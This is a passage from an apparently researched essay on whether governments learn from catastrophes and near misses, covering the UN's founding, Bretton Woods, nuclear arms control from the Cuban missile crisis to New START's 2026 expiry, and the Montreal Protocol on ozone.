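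Franklin Roosevelt had campaigned for the League in 1920 as the Democratic candidate for vice-president. In 1945, as president, he told Congress what the Allies would do differently this time (HistoryCentral, *Address to Congress on the Yalta (Crimea) Conference*). He said of the soldiers who had trusted statesmen to finish the work of peace after the last war, "We failed them then". The Allies would now set up the institutions for keeping the peace before the war ended. They would also take reparations from Germany in machinery and raw materials, because it could never have paid the money they had demanded last time.

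Some of Roosevelt's history was questionable, since some historians think Germany could have paid much more in reparations after the First World War. But he had learned from Wilson's defeat in the Senate. Wilson had taken no senators to the Paris peace conference, so Roosevelt sent equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from Congress to San Francisco, where 50 countries wrote the UN Charter. The Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2.

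| League of Nations | United Nations |
|---|---|
| The United States never joined, and other great powers joined late or left | Permanent Security Council seats for the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China |
| Nearly any Council member could block a decision | Only the five permanent members have a veto |
| The Council could only recommend military action | The Council can order sanctions and authorise force, and its decisions bind all members |
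| Members could leave on two years' notice | The Charter has no procedure for leaving |

The veto was necessary to keep the great powers in the United Nations. Smaller countries disliked it from the start, and Australia led the opposition. In late 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, answered that the history of the "League of vices and faults" proved that only unity among the great powers gave strength, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand. That December the General Assembly asked the permanent members to ensure that the veto did not obstruct the Council, in a resolution reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

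In one respect, the UN is weaker than the League was. The League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland, but a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto its own expulsion. It can also veto other action against itself, as Russia did in February 2022 after invading Ukraine. The Charter also expected governments to place troops at the Council's disposal under special agreements, but the great powers could not agree on the terms, and no government ever signed one.

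President Harry Truman foresaw that the United Nations Charter would depend on states' willingness to use it. In his speech at the close of the San Francisco conference, he said that millions of the dead would be alive if the world had had the Charter a few years earlier, "and above all, the will to use it" (Truman Library, 1945).

### Currencies, civilians and coal

In the early 1930s many governments devalued their currencies to make their exports cheaper, and raised tariffs to keep out imports. As others did the same, the advantage disappeared and world trade shrank. This was the kind of bad equilibrium Yudkowsky describes, because a country that stopped alone would have been worse off.

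Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 to prevent a repeat of the economic disorder that preceded the war. In *Inaugural address by Henry Morgenthau Jr* (1944), the US Treasury secretary, who presided, said that currency disorder had led to unemployment, and then to fascism and war. He said his staff had been studying a remedy since 1941, and that the experts wanted a permanent institution because no country could solve the problem alone.

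*Closing address by Henry Morgenthau, Jr* (1944) matched each new body to an interwar failure. The IMF would help end competitive devaluation. Under its rules, countries kept their exchange rates close to agreed values, and a country short of foreign currency could borrow from the Fund while it corrected the problem. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, now part of the World Bank, would guarantee or make long-term loans to countries ruined by the war. Morgenthau (1945), in *Bretton Woods and International Cooperation*, added that Republicans and Democrats had an equal voice in the American delegation.

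The planners had identified a specific fault and designed a remedy for it, much as air accident investigators do. The remedy lasted less than thirty years in its original form, because its fixed exchange rates broke down between 1971 and 1973. The IMF survived by concentrating on loans to countries in financial crisis.

The laws on atrocities also filled a known gap. The judges who tried the main Nazi leaders at Nuremberg held that they could punish crimes against humanity only in connection with the war, which left out the persecution of German Jews before 1939. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer who had coined the word "genocide" and lost most of his family in the Holocaust, lobbied the UN for a treaty. The Genocide Convention of 1948 made genocide a crime in peace as well as war. But governments set up no international court to try individuals for it until the 1990s. In 1994, during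 a genocide in Rwanda that killed at least half a million people, the Security Council voted to withdraw most of the peacekeepers there.

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in enemy hands, could have come much earlier. The International Committee of the Red Cross had a draft on the same subject in 1934, and the Swiss government was planning a conference to adopt it when war broke out in 1939. Governments adopted the idea only after millions of civilians had died under occupation. As Kingdon would expect, the disaster created an opening for an existing proposal. Germany might well have ignored the treaty, though, even if it had existed during the war.

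France and Germany had fought three wars in 70 years. After 1918, France tried to keep Germany weak. It took over the coal mines of the Saar, and in 1923 it sent troops into the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, when Germany fell behind on reparations. French policy after 1945 began in much the same way. On 9 May 1950, however, the foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under one authority to make war between the two countries "materially impossible". He said that Europe had not united before, and that war had followed. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951.

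This is a good example of Argyris and Schön's double-loop learning, because the French government changed its objective as well as its methods. It also had little choice, because the United States wanted West German industry to recover and Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, had been pressing Schuman for a new policy on Germany.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments also saw that atomic weapons needed international control, but they failed to agree on it. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on the problem. That March, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other American advisers argued in a report that inspection alone would not work, because the same materials and plants can serve power stations or bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Inspectors could then treat any such plant in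 national hands as a clear warning, without having to guess what its owners intended.

Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a version of this to the commission in June. He added that punishment for breaking the rules must be certain and that no country could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it would not give up its veto or open its industry to an authority it expected its rivals to dominate. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

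In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so perhaps no American offer would have stopped him. The American terms were also easy to refuse, since they preserved the US monopoly during the years when the Soviet Union would have been most exposed. Both governments understood the danger, but the learning cycle failed at the stage of making a new rule because neither would go first. At Bretton Woods, a country that misplaced its trust in its partners risked some money and trade, while here it might have risked its survival. The veto, which had helped to correct the League's worst fault, was now one of the obstacles to agreement.

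### Learning or American power?

In *After Victory*, the American political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) offers a well-known explanation of why victors build institutions. A state that wins a great war can dominate the others, go home, or set up an order that the others accept. Weaker states fear being dominated or abandoned. By joining institutions that limit its own freedom, the winner reassures them and gets rules that should keep serving its interests after its lead shrinks. Ikenberry thinks this works best when the winner is far ahead and the states involved are democracies, whose commitments are harder to abandon. Both conditions were stronger in 1945 than in 1919.

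The rival reading, which Ikenberry associates with the political scientist Robert Gilpin, is that international order simply reflects the distribution of power. War reveals who is strongest, and the strongest state sets the terms. Bretton Woods gives this view some support. The main contest there, according to the National WWII Museum, was between Britain and the United States, allies whose soldiers were fighting side by side in Normandy. Britain's chief negotiator, John Maynard Keynes, wanted a new international currency and rules that would make countries with trade surpluses share the burden of adjustment. The United States, which had the largest surplus, refused.

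Neither theory relies much on learning. *Pushing Restraint*, in The National Interest, calls Ikenberry's summary of the settlements "unexceptionable" and doubts that it amounts to much. But power does not explain the content of the rules very well. The United States was already the world's largest economy in 1919 and chose to stay out of the League of Nations. American strength in 1944 does not explain why officials built a currency fund in particular, and they had begun work on it three years earlier, before the Cold War gave them another reason to bind allies to the United States.

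The planners' speeches are imperfect evidence because they were written to win votes, and officials had every reason to present American advantages as lessons of history. But the new rules match the interwar failures closely enough that the lessons were probably more than rhetoric. The United States had the power to decide whose lessons went into the treaties, and it left out most of Keynes's.

### Has war declined?

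No two great powers have fought a war on the scale of the world wars since 1945, and many people credit the postwar institutions. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tested whether this "long peace" could be luck. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) restates his 2018 analysis of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625.

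| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The drop may be less impressive than it looks, because war sizes follow a power law, in which most cases are small and a very few are enormous. If people's heights followed one, Clauset explains, most Americans would be tiny and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see long runs of short people and might wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

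Clauset simulated many histories by keeping the dates of the 95 wars and giving each a size drawn at random from the historical list, so that a war's date had no effect on how large it was likely to be. About 62 percent of these histories still contained a stretch as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. Extending the simulations, he found that large wars would have to stay as rare as they had been since 1940 for about another hundred years before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the underlying risk of large wars has not changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century is about 43 percent.

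Clauset's test rules out only a dramatic improvement, because large wars are so rare that a moderate one would take generations to appear in the figures. Other statisticians have found a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked at the whole range of war sizes and concluded that 1950 was the most likely turning point towards less deadly wars. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the date could also be 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, before and after the world wars. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports some evidence of a decline from 1947.

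Part of the dispute is over whether to adjust battle deaths for population. Spagat and van Weezel's *On the decline of war* divides them by world population, which strengthens the case for a decline. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that this makes almost any record look more peaceful, and that doubling Canada's population would not make a war in Yemen twice as violent. Deaths per head is the right measure of one person's risk, but the number and size of wars are more useful for judging whether institutions restrain governments.

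Long quiet periods have misled people before. The review *Forecasting* (2020) quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who boasted in the 1850s that Britain had enjoyed nearly forty years of peace and that wars were clearly becoming rarer. The review supports the sceptics. Clauset is more optimistic than his model suggests. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said there is convincing evidence that democracy, alliances, trade and bodies such as the UN reduce the risk of war, and he counted the absence of a large war among some European nations as a success.

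Even a proven decline would not show that the institutions caused it, since fear of nuclear weapons may have made governments more cautious. His data also stop before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has killed far more soldiers than his threshold for a large war requires.

### The institutions in 2026

The European project has held up best. The Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired in 2002, after the European Union had taken over its work, and none of its members has gone to war with another. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, though armies still break them. The IMF and the World Bank still operate, and the United States is the largest shareholder in both.

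In July 2026 the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that it had no cash "beyond August", according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). The United States owed about $2 billion from earlier years and was withholding payments partly for ideological reasons, and China had yet to pay about $430 million of its 2026 dues. The General Assembly had just suspended a rule that made the UN return unspent money to its members even when it had never received that money.

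The UN was still operating in October, when Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, slightly below that of 2026. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that the secretariat had already lost 3,116 posts. The same month, India called the level of unpaid dues "unacceptably high" and peacekeeping finances "more worrisome", according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

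Ikenberry's theory implies that institutions should be hard for their founder to abandon. *Reflections on After Victory* (Ikenberry 2019) reconsiders that argument in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China. The United States has not repealed the Charter or formally left the UN, but it can weaken the organisation by not paying its dues. The drafters of 1945, who had worked hard to bring the great powers in, gave the UN few ways to make them pay. A permanent member of the Security Council that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly but keeps its veto.

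## Did nuclear near misses lead to arms control?

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on controlling atomic weapons in 1946, came close to nuclear war in October 1962, and signed a series of agreements from 1963 onwards. If the scare brought about the agreements, governments can learn from a near miss, without the mass deaths that preceded the Geneva Convention of 1949. That would help with AI, where pessimists fear a disaster that nobody would survive to learn from. There is good evidence that the scare led to one small agreement, the Moscow–Washington hotline, but much weaker evidence that it led to the others.

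### Cuba and the hotline

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade. Kennedy had also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

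*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how badly the two governments communicated during the crisis. They relied on ordinary diplomatic channels, which sometimes delayed messages by many hours. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended.

A presidential task force had already recommended a direct link between Washington and Moscow in 1961, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*, but neither the military nor the State Department approved it. In 1962 both governments included better communications in their plans for general disarmament. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* explains that the Soviet government would not separate this from the rest of its plan, so progress depended on settling much harder questions. Six weeks after the crisis, American negotiators proposed a separate agreement on the link.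 The Soviet government accepted in April 1963, the two countries signed the agreement on 20 June, and the teletype link began working on 30 August.

The Cuban missile crisis almost certainly caused the hotline to be set up, or at least determined when it was. The crisis exposed the exact fault that the hotline would correct, and opposition collapsed within months. Kingdon's policy window had opened with hardly any deaths. But the hotline was also easy to agree on, since neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

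The hotline's usefulness has depended on the people sending the messages. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the American and Soviet governments exchanged twenty messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used the line to threaten military action, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving an American fleet closer to Syria. Even so, both governments modernised the hotline three times, and it was still in service when Miller wrote in 2020.

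### The test ban

On 5 August 1963 the American, Soviet and British governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Some participants linked it to the Cuban missile crisis. In his reply to Khrushchev on 28 October 1962, published by the US State Department, Kennedy wrote, "Perhaps now, as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress". Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, traced the trust between the two leaders to the peaceful end of the crisis, according to a summary of his book *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*.

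But Kennedy had been hopeful before the crisis too. In an earlier letter, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, he wrote that they were "within striking distance" of a treaty covering the same three environments, and suggested finishing it by 1 January 1963.

Public alarm about fallout had been building since 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958, and cite a 2001 government study that tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was therefore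 partly a response to harm that was already happening.

The three governments stopped testing in 1958 and began negotiating a complete ban, but the talks stalled over how to verify it. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They long asked for 20 inspections a year and later thought 8 to 10 would be enough, while the Soviet side usually offered three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Testing resumed in 1961, and the talks failed over the same issue after the Cuban crisis.

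The governments reached agreement by dropping the hardest part, a ban on underground tests, so the treaty required no inspections. The United States had proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. He accepted it around the time of a conciliatory speech by Kennedy that June, and negotiators in Moscow then took only 12 days to agree, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

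China was another reason for the treaty. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and his advisers hoped a ban would put pressure on China, which was close to building a bomb. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev too wanted to isolate China.

The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to bargain in 1963, but it does not explain why they bargained over tests. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, which was a large gain for public health. It did little to slow their arms race, because they continued testing underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support conditional on guarantees about further testing.

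### Able Archer and the 1987 treaty

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedure for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Relations were already very tense. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to station new missiles in Western Europe. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response.

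A 1990 review for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without realising it. The reviewers thought Perroots and his colleagues had chosen correctly by instinct, without proper guidance. The historian Simon Miles, who studied Eastern bloc archives, argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders had never expected an imminent attack.

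Whatever the true danger, President Ronald Reagan took Soviet fear seriously. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to find that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States, and he gave a much milder speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. But the scare was only one influence on him. He had begun private talks with the Soviet ambassador in February 1983, and a television film about nuclear war had depressed him that October.

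The scare had even less to do with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up their land-based missiles of this kind. Less than two weeks after Able Archer ended, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks because American missiles were arriving in West Germany. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

Gorbachev believed that security between the two powers could only be mutual, according to *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article. He suspended Soviet nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987 and allowed American scientists to install seismic equipment in the Soviet Union. He also wanted to spend less on weapons. In a televised speech after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, he called it a warning of what nuclear war would do.

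In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The terms were close to what Reagan had offered in 1981, so most of the change had come from the Soviet side, under Gorbachev, who took office 16 months after the 1983 Able Archer exercise.

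### Nye's "nuclear learning"

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye examined how far the two governments had learned from each other and from experience. In what he called simple learning, leaders use new information to adjust their methods but keep the same goals. In complex learning, they see that their goals conflict, so they change their priorities. The distinction is close to Argyris and Schön's single-loop and double-loop learning.

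Nye looked at five areas of the nuclear relationship and found that the degree of learning varied among them. The agreements the two governments had reached by the end of 1987 were also very uneven.

| Nye's area | The question for governments | Agreement by 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Can anyone win a nuclear war? | Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that nobody could |
| Control problems | How can they prevent an accidental war? | The hotline, and a 1971 agreement to notify each other of accidents |
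| Proliferation | Should more countries have the bomb? | The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
| Arms race stability | Which weapons make the other side build more? | A 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and ceilings on missile launchers |
| Deterrent force structure | How many weapons, and of what kind, are enough? | Little beyond the INF Treaty |

The Cuban missile crisis mattered most for control problems. Leaders learned that they could blunder into a war neither side wanted, and they could act on that lesson while remaining rivals. Deciding how many weapons were enough would have required them to change their military goals.

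Nye also argued that learning and regimes, the rules and expectations that governments share, shape each other. Officials who were not in office during a crisis can learn its lessons through a treaty's inspections and regular meetings. When the treaty ends, their successors lose part of that training.

### Accidents that taught little

The political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records for nuclear accidents and false alarms, and found much less learning. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how, on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots prepared to take off in interceptors carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

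On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American radar operators reported a missile launch from Cuba towards Florida. Someone was running a test tape that simulated an attack just as a satellite came into view. In 1979 a similar mistake made computers at North America's air defence headquarters show a massive Soviet attack.

Sagan found that military organisations often hid nuclear near misses or explained them away. The causes were often unclear, so commanders could choose an interpretation that protected their reputations. Junior staff who expected blame had reason to keep quiet, and secrecy stopped lessons from passing between units. Pilots who report mistakes to NASA get some protection from punishment, but the crews handling nuclear weapons had no similar protection.

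The military did learn from some accidents. In January 1966 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares in Spain, and two of the bombs scattered plutonium over farmland. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland with four more on board. The air force had kept flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine alert after Palomares, but it stopped after Thule.

Officials could not learn from a near miss they did not know about. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank who happened to be aboard, helped calm him down. Some other Soviet submariners doubt Orlov's account.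 American officials learned of the torpedo only decades later, long after they had drawn their conclusions about their handling of the crisis.

The Cuban missile crisis convinced some people that they needed more weapons. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. The Soviet build-up had already begun, so the crisis was at most one reason for the growth that followed. The world had roughly 29,000 nuclear warheads in 1962 and about 70,000 in 1986. There are now about 12,000, but most of the reduction came with the end of the Cold War.

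### Arms control in 2026

The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, saying it needed protection against smaller hostile states. In 2019 it withdrew from the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. That left New START, a 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

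President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump wanted a new and better treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

The United States justified letting the treaty lapse largely by pointing to China. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, making a two-country treaty obsolete. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) also estimates about 600. China refuses to negotiate reductions while the American and Russian arsenals remain far larger. Both arguments have some merit, but the United States and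 Russia could have kept their limits on each other while disagreeing over whether to include China.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball pointed out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement about disarmament in 2022.

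American officials are planning to give tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes a larger role, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). They may also put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's long-range forces, which could ease the pressure to build more long-range weapons. The leaders' shared statement therefore does not settle how much risk their governments will accept.

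The reforms prompted by the near misses lasted longest when they required little of either side. The hotline and the ban on atmospheric tests have outlasted the Soviet Union, and no country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980. Limits on the largest arsenals, which required more of both sides, began in 1972 and lasted, with some gaps, until February 2026. They survived far longer than the eight years that passed before Congress loosened Dodd-Frank, but they did not eliminate the weapons.

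## How did governments act on ozone before mass harm?

In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. No one could yet identify a person whom the damage had hurt. The treaty is probably the best-known example of anticipatory action, which means regulation adopted before the harm it addresses has occurred on a large scale. But scientists had found a huge seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica two years earlier, so people still argue about whether governments acted on a theory or reacted to the shock of that discovery.

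| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predict that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) will destroy ozone |
| March 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves the use of the main CFCs by 1998 |
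| March 1988 | An international panel of scientists concludes that CFCs are the main cause of the hole |
| June 1990 | Governments agree to end CFC use in richer countries by 2000 |

### The prediction

Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam because the gases do not burn, are not poisonous and hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually happened to them. In a paper in *Nature*, they reasoned that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

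- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The loss is much faster over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US agency for weather and oceans, explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and clouds form in it. Chlorine and bromine from human-made compounds interact with the cloud particles, which speeds up the destruction. Molina and Rowland had expected a gradual thinning over the whole planet and did not foresee this faster loss.

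CFC makers disputed the theory, but Americans took it seriously and began buying fewer sprays. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate substances it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere, without proof that harm had occurred. The 1978 ban covered sprays, the easiest use of CFCs to give up because pumps and other propellants were cheap. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted CFC sprays. Most other countries did little, and CFC use in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing.

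The scientific case then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 percent. When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, the two sides each proposed a rule that would cost them almost nothing. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays, as they had already done. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, and its own producers still had capacity to spare.

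The resulting Vienna Convention recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 2025). Governments promised to share research and keep negotiating towards a protocol with actual limits.

### Was the hole a focusing event?

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. NASA's satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software had marked them as probable errors, and NASA's researchers were still checking them when the British paper came out.

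The ozone hole only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was concentrated in one place and revealed that much greater harm was possible. But it had opened gradually over several years and hurt nobody, and almost nobody lived under it.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately did not discuss the Antarctic ozone hole, because scientists could not yet explain it. Some blamed chlorine, while others suspected a change in air currents or the solar cycle. A treaty justified by the hole would have been hard to defend if air currents had turned out to be the cause. The negotiators relied instead on computer models of worldwide ozone loss, which did not predict the hole. The decisive evidence came from NASA aircraft that flew into the hole from Chile in August and September 1987 and found the most chlorine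 monoxide (ClO) where there was least ozone. NASA announced the results about two weeks after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

The political scientist Karen Litfin disagreed in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that the ozone hole changed the negotiations even though it was not on the agenda, because it made people more willing to accept precautions without proof.

The chronology partly supports each of them. The aerosol bans, the Vienna Convention and the decision to go on negotiating all came before the news of the hole. So did a 1984 lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which led to a deadline for the EPA to decide on further rules. But in March 1985 governments could not agree even on spray cans, and thirty months later they agreed to halve the main CFCs. A 1986 scientific assessment also contributed by showing that growing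 CFC use would cause large ozone losses. In the United States the outcome remained uncertain until a few months before the signing. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty. The ridicule hurt the treaty's opponents, and President Reagan sided with his negotiators.

The ozone hole probably made the 1987 cuts deeper. Its effect on the next round of cuts is much clearer. In March 1988 the panel of scientists blamed CFCs for the hole and reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern hemisphere. Governments responded in 1990 by replacing the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out, and in 1992 moved the deadline for richer countries up to 1996.

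Governments acted on ozone before mass harm to people, which counts against the idea that they need a catastrophe to act. But before scientists discovered the ozone hole, the theory that CFCs deplete ozone had led only to a few national bans on CFCs in spray cans and a convention that set no limits. Governments adopted strong measures after scientists had measured real damage to the ozone layer.

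### A treaty that could be tightened

The Montreal Protocol's 1987 cuts were too small to save the ozone layer, and the negotiators had expected to revise them. Countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then reduce it to 20 percent below that level from 1993 and 50 percent below from 1998. Members can speed up the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covers. If they try and fail to agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority is enough, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify for itself.

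Expert panels report to the treaty's members at least every four years. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes the scientific panel's assessments as direct input to the treaty process. Another panel studies technology and costs, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists the financial and practical information it supplied before this year's negotiations. That panel's committees have included engineers from the companies that used CFCs, who knew which substitutes worked. These regular reports let members check results and change the rules without waiting for a new crisis.

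Members of the Montreal Protocol also may not trade CFCs with non-members, and the restrictions extend to some products that contain CFCs. A country that stayed out to profit from the chemicals would therefore lose most of its customers and suppliers. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), considered this threat central to the treaty's success. Under an ordinary pollution agreement, a country does best by letting others make the cuts, but once enough countries had joined the Protocol, staying out became more expensive than joining.

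Poorer countries had used few CFCs and done little to cause the problem. The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India did not think this was enough. In 1990 the protocol's members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country is now a member.

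Countries still bargain hard over the fund. The treaty's technology panel estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, calls the sum adequate.

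### Why producers gave in

DuPont, an American chemical company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs threatened health. It then spent years arguing that no such evidence existed. Around 1980 it largely stopped looking for substitutes, because new regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives cost several times as much.

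In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFCs and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article that regulation suited DuPont by then. A limit on cheap CFCs would create demand for more expensive replacements, which DuPont was well placed to sell. An international rule would also bind its European competitors, whereas another American rule would hurt only American firms.

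The science still made a difference. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists published its findings, and on 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

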